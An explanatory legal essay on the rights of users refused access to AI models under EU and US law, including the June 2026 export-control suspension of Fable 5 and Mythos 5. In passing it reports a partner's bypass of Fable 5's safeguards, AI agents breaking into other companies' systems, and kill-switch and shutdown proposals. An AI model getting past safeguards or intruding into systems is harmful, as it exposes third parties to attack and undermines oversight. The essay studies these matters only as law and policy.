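The attack figures do not give a false negative rate for real use, because testers know which of their requests are harmful, while a company does not know how many harmful requests from its users it missed. The 99 per cent figure covers one known technique and does not predict how well the classifier will do against a new one.

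Anthropic's other reports can also mislead readers who take them for error rates. The system card describes very low rates of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) in areas such as user wellbeing and bias, but those tests measure the model's own responses, not how often the separate biology and cybersecurity classifiers make mistakes. The overview in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, before Fable 5 existed. It contains no error rates itself but refers readers to separate data templates.

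Newer models have narrower safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. All these figures concern one company's products. OpenAI and Google use different classifiers and rules, so the figures are a poor guide to how often those companies wrongly refuse someone.

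## What does the law require of a company that refuses access?

Refused users need information from the company to find out whether their own case was a mistake, because published error rates don't show this. Their right to that information depends mainly on where they live. People in the European Union can usually demand their data and sometimes an explanation and a human review, while people in the United States can usually demand little beyond what the company's terms promise. Neither legal system gives people a general right to use a powerful model.

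### When does a company's refusal count as the state's?

Courts do not apply the US Constitution's due process clauses to private companies. This is partly to leave companies free to choose whom they deal with, and partly because a state should not be held responsible for decisions it did not control.

This limit holds even for companies that resemble public bodies more than an AI provider does. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania electricity company cut off a customer who said she had received no notice or hearing. The state regulated the company heavily and had let it become nearly a local monopoly. The US Supreme Court still held that the company had acted as a private company, because the state had approved its power to disconnect customers but had not ordered it to do so.

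Courts make exceptions under several overlapping tests, known as the state action tests:

- **Public function:** the company does something that has traditionally been the state's exclusive job, such as running elections.
- **Compulsion:** officials forced the decision, or encouraged it so strongly that it was really theirs.
- **Joint action:** officials and the company took part together in the decision.
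- **Entwinement:** public officials are so involved in running the private body that it is effectively public.

Among current programmes, Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, is the most likely to count as state action, because the US government takes part in reviewing every applicant. Anthropic also works with the government to expand the number of eligible organisations. The public function argument is weak because choosing customers for a product has never been exclusively the state's job. The entwinement argument is also weak because government officials do not run Anthropic.

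The stronger arguments depend on who makes the final decision, which is unclear from Anthropic's description. If officials supply information and Anthropic decides, *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023) suggests that the decision is private. In that case, a California state office flagged a user's post to Twitter, which later suspended the account. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Twitter had used its own judgement under its own rules. But a refusal looks like compulsion if it follows an official's veto, and like joint action if officials and Anthropic's staff decide each application together.

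An applicant who passed one of these tests would still have to show an interest that due process protects. The Supreme Court held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that a person must have a legitimate claim of entitlement to a benefit, not just a hope of receiving it. Anthropic sets no pass mark for its eligibility factors and can withdraw access after granting it, so neither applicants nor existing members have an obvious entitlement. If officials publicly called a firm a security risk while denying it access, the firm might instead claim an injury to its reputation and business. Even then, damages from Anthropic would be unlikely, because in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Court refused to let people sue private companies for damages over constitutional violations committed on the federal government's behalf.

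Due process might give users little protection even if the government openly controlled access. Mark and Scher judge the due process risk of licensing AI developers "negligible". They are discussing the developers' rights, and licensing would affect a user who wants to buy access from a developer less directly.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly to private companies, including foreign ones that offer services to people in the EU. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with exceptions.

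The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An AI company would probably rely on contract or consent. In either case, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, Article 22 is more likely to give a refused person access to human intervention than to stop a company from automating refusals. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as the biometric data a company may extract from a selfie in an identity check. A company would normally need explicit consent to base a decision on such data.

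Before 2023, a company that scored people could try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. After a bank rejected a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

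In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The same reasoning could apply if an outside contractor scored the risk of giving an applicant access to an AI model and the AI company nearly always followed the score. It fits an ordinary identity check less well, because matching a face to a passport does not predict what someone will do.

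The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her creditworthiness too low. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

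If the agency believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests. An AI company could make a similar argument if it worried that an explanation would help attackers get past its checks. But under this ruling it could not refuse every request simply by citing confidentiality.

A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but that person must do more than approve the software's result. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. It found that losing the account affected the drivers significantly, and that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. An AI company whose reviewers see only a classifier's label could face the same objection.

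Many AI refusals will fall outside Article 22 because their effects are not significant enough. A single blocked request that a weaker model then answers is unlikely to qualify. A ban is a stronger case if it stops someone from earning a living, and a refused verification application falls somewhere in between. Article 22 also protects only individuals, so a firm refused access to one of the organisation-only cybersecurity tiers cannot use it.

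### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act was written mainly for services that carry other people's content, such as social networks and online marketplaces. It places more duties on some types of service than on others, and Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. When a host restricts content or suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks the host's terms, it must give "clear and specific" reasons. It must include the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision.

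Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public. Most small companies are exempt. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge through the platform's internal system. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows the decision was wrong, and it may not decide complaints solely by automated means. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

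It is unclear how much of an AI service these articles cover. Anthropic accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai, which its Irish subsidiary provides in the EU, fall within the Act. Its measures include acting against the accounts of users who break its rules, but its overview does not list which features the Act covers. A page on which users publish their conversations would fit the definition of an online platform quite well. A saved private chat looks more like hosting, because the company stores it for the user but does not show it to anyone else. A model that a business reaches only through its own software may be neither an online platform nor a hosting service.

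A person banned for what they typed in private chats therefore has an arguable right to reasons under Article 17, but probably not to the complaint system or the outside body. Someone banned for material they published through the same service might have all three. This distinction made sense for social media, where publication was what mattered, but it makes less sense for AI, where a ban over private requests can harm someone as much as a ban over published material.

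A refused verification application is further outside the Act, because the company is declining to give the applicant a stronger service rather than restricting something they uploaded. The same is true of a ban based on a user's age or location.

### Business users and high-risk systems

The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 has rules that would suit a small firm cut off from a model. Under Article 4, a platform that restricts or suspends a business user must state its reasons, including the specific facts, by the time the restriction or suspension takes effect. It must give 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether, with exceptions for legal obligations and repeated violations. Article 11 requires all but small platforms to run a free internal complaint system.

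But the regulation covers intermediaries that help businesses reach consumers, such as app stores and travel-booking sites. A biotechnology firm that uses a model to design experiments is buying a service for itself, so the AI company is not an intermediary. The regulation could apply if an AI company ran a store where developers offered tools to consumers and removed one of those tools.

Article 86 of the AI Act, "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", is equally limited in scope. It lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them and that relied on certain high-risk AI systems. The Act lists those systems by use, including hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits, but not deciding who may use an AI model. The list also excludes biometric checks that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, so a failed passport-and-selfie check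 does not qualify. Under Article 86, an AI company could therefore have to explain why its software rejected a job applicant, but not why its classifiers turned away a customer.

### What has the Digital Omnibus changed?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed two laws, together called the Digital Omnibus, to simplify the EU's digital rules. EU legislators adopted the one on AI on 8 July 2026, and it was due to enter into force on 27 July, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The law's main purpose was to delay and simplify duties under the AI Act. The delay makes little difference to refused users, because Article 86 did not cover them.

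The other proposal, on data, would change the GDPR and the platform-to-business regulation but not the Digital Services Act. It was not law by late November 2026. The EU's member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had no position as of 25 October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). On 17 November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned.

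The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The rewrite would also let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Member states appear to have rejected these changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the changes seemed to have disappeared from the Council's text. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June working paper, does not mention Article 22 in its list of the main GDPR amendments.

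The same paper also proposes criteria for deciding when a person's request to a company is excessive. This change is less conspicuous but could matter more to refused users, because it could affect requests for data and explanations. Some governments wanted to let companies refuse requests they had "reasonable grounds to believe" were excessive or abusive. The Council presidency objected that this would weaken people's rights.

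For business users, the Commission proposed repealing the platform-to-business regulation but keeping some articles, including those on suspension and complaints, until the end of 2032. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the member states' June draft, would instead delete only selected articles. It would keep the rules on suspension and complaints with no end date but remove those on outside mediation.

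### Contracts and consumer protection in the United States

In American law, a company's obligations depend first on its contract, and AI companies write contracts that leave them wide discretion. Anthropic, for example, reserves an unconditional power to withdraw a grant. California courts imply a duty of good faith into every contract, so a company could not use such a power dishonestly, for instance to avoid paying a refund it owed. But judges rarely use that duty to override a clear term, and a rejected applicant may have no contract for the programme.

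Consumer protection law mostly punishes broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and Californians who have lost money can sue under the state's unfair competition law. A company that advertised an appeal but never read the appeals would face much more legal risk than one that said it offered no appeal. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on language-model development was closer to being deceptive, but the company had described it in its system card, which would make deception harder to prove.

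State laws on automated decisions are of limited use to someone refused access to an AI model. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, and that Congress has not overridden them. Those that give individuals rights over automated decisions usually list the subjects they cover. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require notice, an explanation on request and, in many cases, a way to opt out, but only for decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Refusing someone access to an AI model may make their job harder, but it is not a decision to hire or dismiss them.

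Some states use wider wording. Minnesota gives people the right to question the result of automated profiling and learn the reason for it when the decision concerns one of a list of subjects, which includes "essential goods or services". A court might one day regard a general AI model as essential, but it would be much harder to argue that specialised access to its virology capabilities is. The law also excludes people acting in a commercial or employment role, as most applicants to a verification programme are. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 used a similar list, but the state replaced the Act in May 2026.

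Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish between a duty that binds an agency and a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina, for example, directs its agencies to notify people affected by AI but specifies that this duty creates no enforceable right. In 2024, the federal government required its agencies to give notice and an opt-out. It dropped both requirements in April 2025 but kept human oversight and appeals. If officials used AI to help vet applicants for a company's model, the applicants might never learn of it.

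### Could *Potvin* reach an AI company?

Since the nineteenth century, California courts have required some private organisations to follow a fair procedure before expelling a member. The leading modern case is the California Supreme Court's *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (2000).

Louis Potvin, an obstetrician with more than 35 years in practice, was one of 16,000 participants on two lists of doctors approved by the insurer MetLife. His contract let either side end it without cause on 30 days' notice. In 1992 MetLife removed him. When he pressed for a reason, MetLife said he did not meet its malpractice standard, which excluded doctors with more than two lawsuits or $50,000 in payouts. Patients had sued Potvin four times, all before he joined the lists. Three had dropped their claims and the fourth had settled for $713,000. He asked for a hearing and got no reply. He alleged that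 other insurers then removed him too, and that he kept only "a small fraction" of his patients.

The court held, by four votes to three, that an insurer owes a fair procedure if it has "power so substantial" that removing an ordinary, competent doctor would significantly impair that doctor's ability to practise in a particular area. Potvin's lost income was relevant but not conclusive, because the test is objective. If MetLife had that power, its decision had to be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair", and Potvin should get notice of the grounds and a chance to respond. MetLife could still set its own standards. The court sent the case back for a decision on how much power MetLife had.

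Two parts of the ruling would help a refused AI user. The court held that the "without cause" clause could not take away the right to a fair procedure, so an AI company could not rely on similar wording in its terms. The court also discussed earlier cases in which it had protected an applicant, an orthodontist named Pinsker. He had won the right to have his membership application considered fairly because membership was a "practical necessity" for success in his field. Existing members have broader protection than applicants, since taking away a benefit is usually more serious than refusing one.

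A person refused access would have difficulty proving that the company has enough power over their work. Looser safeguards made little difference in Anthropic's broad test of scientific tasks, and an ordinary, competent biologist can still work without them or try a competitor's model. Someone who tests clients' computer defences for a living would have a stronger claim if clients came to expect work that only a few vetted models could do. The court suggested that a "handful" of dominant insurers could have enough power if doctors could not practise without them, so the company need not be a monopolist. A shared blacklist among AI companies would also strengthen the claim, because one refusal would then lead to others, as Potvin said had happened to him.

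Even then, a court would have to extend the doctrine to cover an AI company, which sells a tool. The professional bodies and hospital in the earlier cases controlled entry to a profession or specialty, and MetLife controlled doctors' access to patients. The test also refers to a geographic area, which means little for a service sold over the internet. The claimant must also show an economic loss. In *Vaughn v. Barnett* (2011), a ruling excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, a California appeals court rejected a claim by people whose removal from office had not affected their economic interests. A hobbyist or student would probably fail for the same reason.

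An AI company would make arguments like those in Justice Brown's dissent in *Potvin*. She thought the doctrine should apply only to monopolies, and that the majority's test was too vague for an insurer to know in advance whether it owed a hearing. She also asked why doctors should get a hearing when laid-off textile workers and bank employees did not. That last point is a strong objection to a special right for AI users, who would have to explain why someone who loses a software tool should get more procedure than someone who loses a job.

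AI companies might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many lawsuits over content. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court used it to dismiss a banned user's contract and unfair-competition claims. But the law protects decisions about publishing other people's content, and refusing to let someone use a model is not obviously such a decision. On present facts, a *Potvin* claim would probably fail for lack of market power before a court had to decide whether Section 230 applies.

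### A biologist refused in Berlin and in San Francisco

Suppose a self-employed virologist applies to an AI company's biology verification programme. She passes the identity check, but the company rejects her without giving a reason, though her ordinary account still works.

| What she might demand | In Berlin | In San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Her personal data, including any risk score | yes, with exceptions | yes, with exceptions |
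| Correction of wrong data | yes | yes |
| An explanation of a fully automated refusal | yes, if the effect on her is significant | no |
| Human review of a fully automated refusal | yes, if the effect on her is significant | only if the company offers it |
| Reasons for a refusal by a human reviewer | no clear right | only if *Potvin* applies |
| Admission to the programme | no | no |

An applicant in Berlin who is refused access should start with a request under Article 15 of the GDPR, which the company must normally answer within a month. She can request her data and ask whether software alone made the decision. If it did, the main dispute under Article 22 will be whether the refusal affects her significantly enough, and lost contracts would be her best evidence. If the company withholds an explanation for security reasons, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.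 If a person made the decision after properly considering her application, she can still get her data, but Article 22 no longer helps.

German law might fill part of that gap. In 2018, after a club banned a football fan from stadiums across Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court held that an organiser who opens an event to the general public cannot exclude someone arbitrarily, and should normally hear them first and give reasons on request. In 2021, the Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook's terms on blocking accounts were invalid because they did not guarantee users advance notice, reasons and a chance to respond. Both rulings would help her more if the company banned her ordinary account, because it offers such accounts to nearly everyone. A verification programme is selective by design, so she would find it harder to argue that the company had opened it to the public.

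In San Francisco, she can use California's privacy law to request her data from the company, which normally has 45 days to reply. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this right covers inferences a business has drawn about a person, so the company might have to disclose a risk score unless it proves that an exception applies. She can also ask the company to correct errors, which would help if it had confused her with someone else. If she suspects that it rejected her because of her race or citizenship, she has a separate claim under the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act, although the company would have a defence if it was following a government order.

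Otherwise she would have to rely on the company's own promises or on an ambitious *Potvin* claim. She could spend years in court to win notice and a chance to reply, and the company could then lawfully reject her again.

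## What procedure is owed when a government orders access cut off?

Courts rarely apply the Constitution when an AI company turns a customer away, because the company is private. That reason no longer applies when the government orders the company to do it. The dispute is then about whom the Constitution protects, whether the danger was too urgent for a hearing, and how much evidence officials may keep secret. All three questions arose in June 2026, in what Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

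### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally.

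The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while still evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use that model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained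 an additional classifier, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when Anthropic refused. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told an interviewer that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his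 own bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. After testing the reported results, it said several less capable models could reproduce them. It also said that researchers from the centre Kessler had mentioned considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of their view, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

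The two sides disagreed on facts that a hearing could have tested, such as whether Anthropic had refused a reasonable request to fix the problem. They settled through private letters instead. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that this left no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. Other developers therefore could not learn how to avoid a similar order.

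Outsiders also could not rule out a worse motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. A court or Congress could have compared written reasons with the evidence, though the reasons alone would not have proved good faith.

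### How export law avoids ordinary procedure

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

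Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is not obvious why a Canadian programmer needed a licence under either power.

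It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights, the numbers that make up the model. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that remote use of software was not an export if the underlying technology stayed where it was. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export control, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

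Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer that helped someone build a regulated cyber weapon might be controlled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and identified no such items. The government could also argue that foreign rivals copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, but export rules do not usually treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it.

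These doubts would matter a great deal for most federal decisions, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to publish most new rules in draft and take comments, and it lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. But Congress has exempted export control from the Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with exceptions such as civil penalties.

Someone challenging an export decision can still argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but this is very hard to prove. A Chinese textile company made that argument after the department put it on a trade blacklist over forced labour, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the listing (Justia, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, 2022). *Contrary to National Security*, an article in a Columbia University law journal, describes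 a similar defeat for the delivery company FedEx, which objected that the department was holding it liable for shipments it did not know were illegal. FedEx had to show that officials had blatantly misread the statute, and it might have done better if it could have argued that the policy was arbitrary.

There are few checks inside the government either. Kessler said that his bureau could issue an "is informed" letter without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although those departments review applications for export licences. More departments therefore review an application for a licence than have to approve the order that makes the licence necessary. Commerce Department regulations let people directly harmed by many of its export decisions appeal within 45 days, but the decision stays in force during the appeal unless the reviewer suspends it. The reviewer is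 the under secretary, and Kessler, who held that post, had publicly defended this order.

### Who could have challenged it?

Anthropic had the strongest claim because the order was addressed to it and stopped it from selling its own product. It chose to negotiate. A company in its position has good reasons to, since a lawsuit might take longer and antagonise the agency that can lift the order. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But users could not count on it to argue their side, because its interests differed from theirs. The deal of 26 June, for example, restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations while Fable 5's users kept waiting.

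One of those users, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June; Anthropic was not a party. The company, in San Jose, makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It told the court that the harm was "existential" because it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the law protected the model as informational material.

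The government lifted the order a week later, which removed the need for an urgent injunction but did not necessarily end the case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government had taken him off its no-fly list, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on. Legion could similarly argue that the government has not shown that it will not issue a second export order.

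Users who claim a right to a hearing face a different problem, because a government order may affect them only indirectly. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying for care at a nursing home, so many residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no constitutional right to a hearing because the decision was about the home and affected them only indirectly. American users of Fable 5 were in much the same position. The order did not apply to them, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users in time.

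Foreign users have a stronger argument against applying *O'Bannon*, because the order singled them out. Those living in the United States have due process rights, but American courts generally deny such rights to foreigners abroad who have no substantial connection to the country. Most of the people the order affected most directly therefore could not invoke the Constitution. American users had its protection, but the order affected them only indirectly. The government did not notify any of these users or give them a way to explain how the shutdown would harm them.

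### Fair procedure when the evidence is secret

American courts have worked out what fair procedure requires in security cases mainly through disputes over property and travel. In 2012, the Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon near a naval training area. CFIUS, a committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, investigated the purchase, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had met officials and sent them written arguments, but the officials never showed Ralls the evidence, so it had to guess what worried them.

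In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated due process when the president blocked a purchase by the company Ralls. Ralls was entitled to notice of the official action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence, though the government could keep classified evidence secret. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a purchase, but the court held that it could still review the procedure. Courts might likewise be able to hear due process claims about export controls, because the export control exemption excludes review under the Administrative Procedure Act but does not mention the Constitution.

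The no-fly list cases concern people rather than companies, and those people are listed because of a prediction about what they might do. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen people who believed they were on the list sued. They had applied for redress, but the government would not say whether they were listed or why. A federal judge in Oregon held that this was unconstitutional. She ordered the government to tell them whether they were on the list and, if they were, to give them enough of the reasons to respond. If the reasons were classified, officials could write an unclassified summary or show the evidence to a lawyer with security clearance.

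The government then told seven of the thirteen, years after they first complained, that they were not on the list. Under its revised procedure, American citizens and permanent residents whom airlines had turned away could learn their status, usually get a summary of the reasons, and reply in writing. The head of the Transportation Security Administration would make the final decision.

Four people who remained on the list argued that this was still not enough, because the government had withheld some of its reasons and the underlying evidence, and had refused them a live hearing. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), another federal appeals court ruled against them. It accepted that security could justify all three omissions and that the summaries had told these four people enough to respond. Under this low standard, someone can lose the ability to fly without questioning a witness or seeing the evidence.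 But it still rules out a refusal with no reasons at all, which matters because several people in *Latif* had spent years trying to clear their names from a list they were not on.

European courts demanded more in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze in 2001 after a United Nations committee linked him to al-Qaeda. In 2008 the EU's highest court accepted that officials could freeze assets without warning, because the owner might otherwise move them. But it struck down the measure against Kadi because nobody had told him the grounds, even afterwards. The EU then sent him a short summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen.

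In 2013 the court ruled for Kadi again. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons is specific enough and supported by evidence. Officials could ask to keep evidence from Kadi for security reasons, but the judges would disregard any evidence that officials did not show them. This review by judges is the main advantage of the European approach over the no-fly procedure. A summary lets an innocent person reply, but someone independent also has to check that the evidence supports the summary.

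### Did the June order meet these standards?

On its face, the letter of 12 June failed the *Ralls* test. Anthropic had notice of the action but not of the detailed grounds, and it had no written evidence to rebut. If Sacks was right that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, the company had some warning. But Ralls also knew that officials were worried about its wind farms, and the court did not think that was enough.

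The government's best defence is urgency. The footnote in *Goldberg* cited earlier rulings that let officials act first and hold a hearing later, for example to seize spoiled food. Anyone who learned of a serious bypass could have used it immediately. But urgency better justifies withholding the details from the public than from Anthropic. A suspect who is warned can empty a bank account, whereas Anthropic needed to know about the weakness to fix it. Officials could have sent a confidential written summary with the order and required a response within days. They might even have shown Anthropic classified evidence, because the company already had a Top Secret facility clearance.

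Anthropic reviewed the report and the evidence with officials over the following two weeks, so it got something like a hearing after the fact. The process worked fairly quickly, but Anthropic had no right to it, nobody independent took part, and a smaller company without the same access to officials might have waited much longer.

Two rulings on the Pentagon's earlier blacklisting of Anthropic point in different directions on how courts might treat such an order. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first. It applied the *Mathews* test and cited *Ralls*. It also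 relied on a D.C. Circuit opinion by Judge Garcia (2026), issued nine days earlier, on the Pentagon's listing of the Chinese technology company Hesai as a military company. The court held that, without a particular need for urgency, officials must disclose their unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply.

A secret procedure can produce mistakes that notice would prevent, as this case shows. The Pentagon's entire case was a four-page memorandum, most of which concerned the risk that Anthropic would disable or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic had no way to do that once a model was deployed, and the government did not dispute this in court. The Pentagon could have resolved the concern with a single letter to Anthropic beforehand. The government also placed the whole record on the court's public docket, which undermined any claim that the need for secrecy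 had prevented it from giving notice.

But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. It found that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under that statute or the Constitution, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One judge dissented, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. This ruling carries more weight than the California one because it comes from an appeals court, and Legion filed its case in Washington, where D.C. Circuit rulings are binding. Neither decision concerned export controls, however, and it is easier to argue that a military should use its own judgement in choosing suppliers than that a government should do so in banning sales to the public.

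### The 2 June executive order and later proposals

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

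Earlier testing could have prevented the June dispute by finding the bypass before the public had access. But the framework does not say what should happen if the government and a developer disagree about the results. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which criticises the shutdown, notes that the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The White House therefore also had no procedure for refusing a licence, and it turned to export law when it wanted to stop a release.

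A voluntary system can restrict access with even less procedure than an order. On 26 June another developer, at the government's request, released its new models only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Everyone else had to wait and had no order to challenge. Companies can in principle refuse such requests. Officials had reportedly asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and it had resisted. A developer that remembers what happened next might not feel free to refuse. If a court agreed, a user who was denied access could argue that the government had compelled the company's decision.

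The proposals in Congress deal more with the government's power to cut off access than with the procedure it must follow. The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether the Commerce Department can control remote use of a model, which would take away Legion's best argument. Because the Act would amend the export statute, new orders would still be exempt from ordinary procedure and review, as the June order was, unless Congress also changed the exemption.

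The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the federal cybersecurity agency order developers to include a mechanism for slowing, suspending or shutting down their systems, according to CyberScoop. Its sponsors were responding to AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. This danger differs from misuse by customers and may require a faster response. Even so, building the mechanism does not settle what evidence would justify using it.

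A proposal in War on the Rocks comes closer to what the courts have required. Congress would create a body to evaluate models and, separately, a narrow emergency power to act on its findings. Officials using that power would have to issue a written, proportionate and time-limited decision, which courts could review. The company could respond to that decision, as in *Ralls*, if officials also had to disclose the evidence or a usable summary. Court review would provide the check that mattered in *Kadi* if judges could see the secret evidence. A proportionality rule would have made officials explain why they needed to bar every foreign national to deal with one reported bypass.

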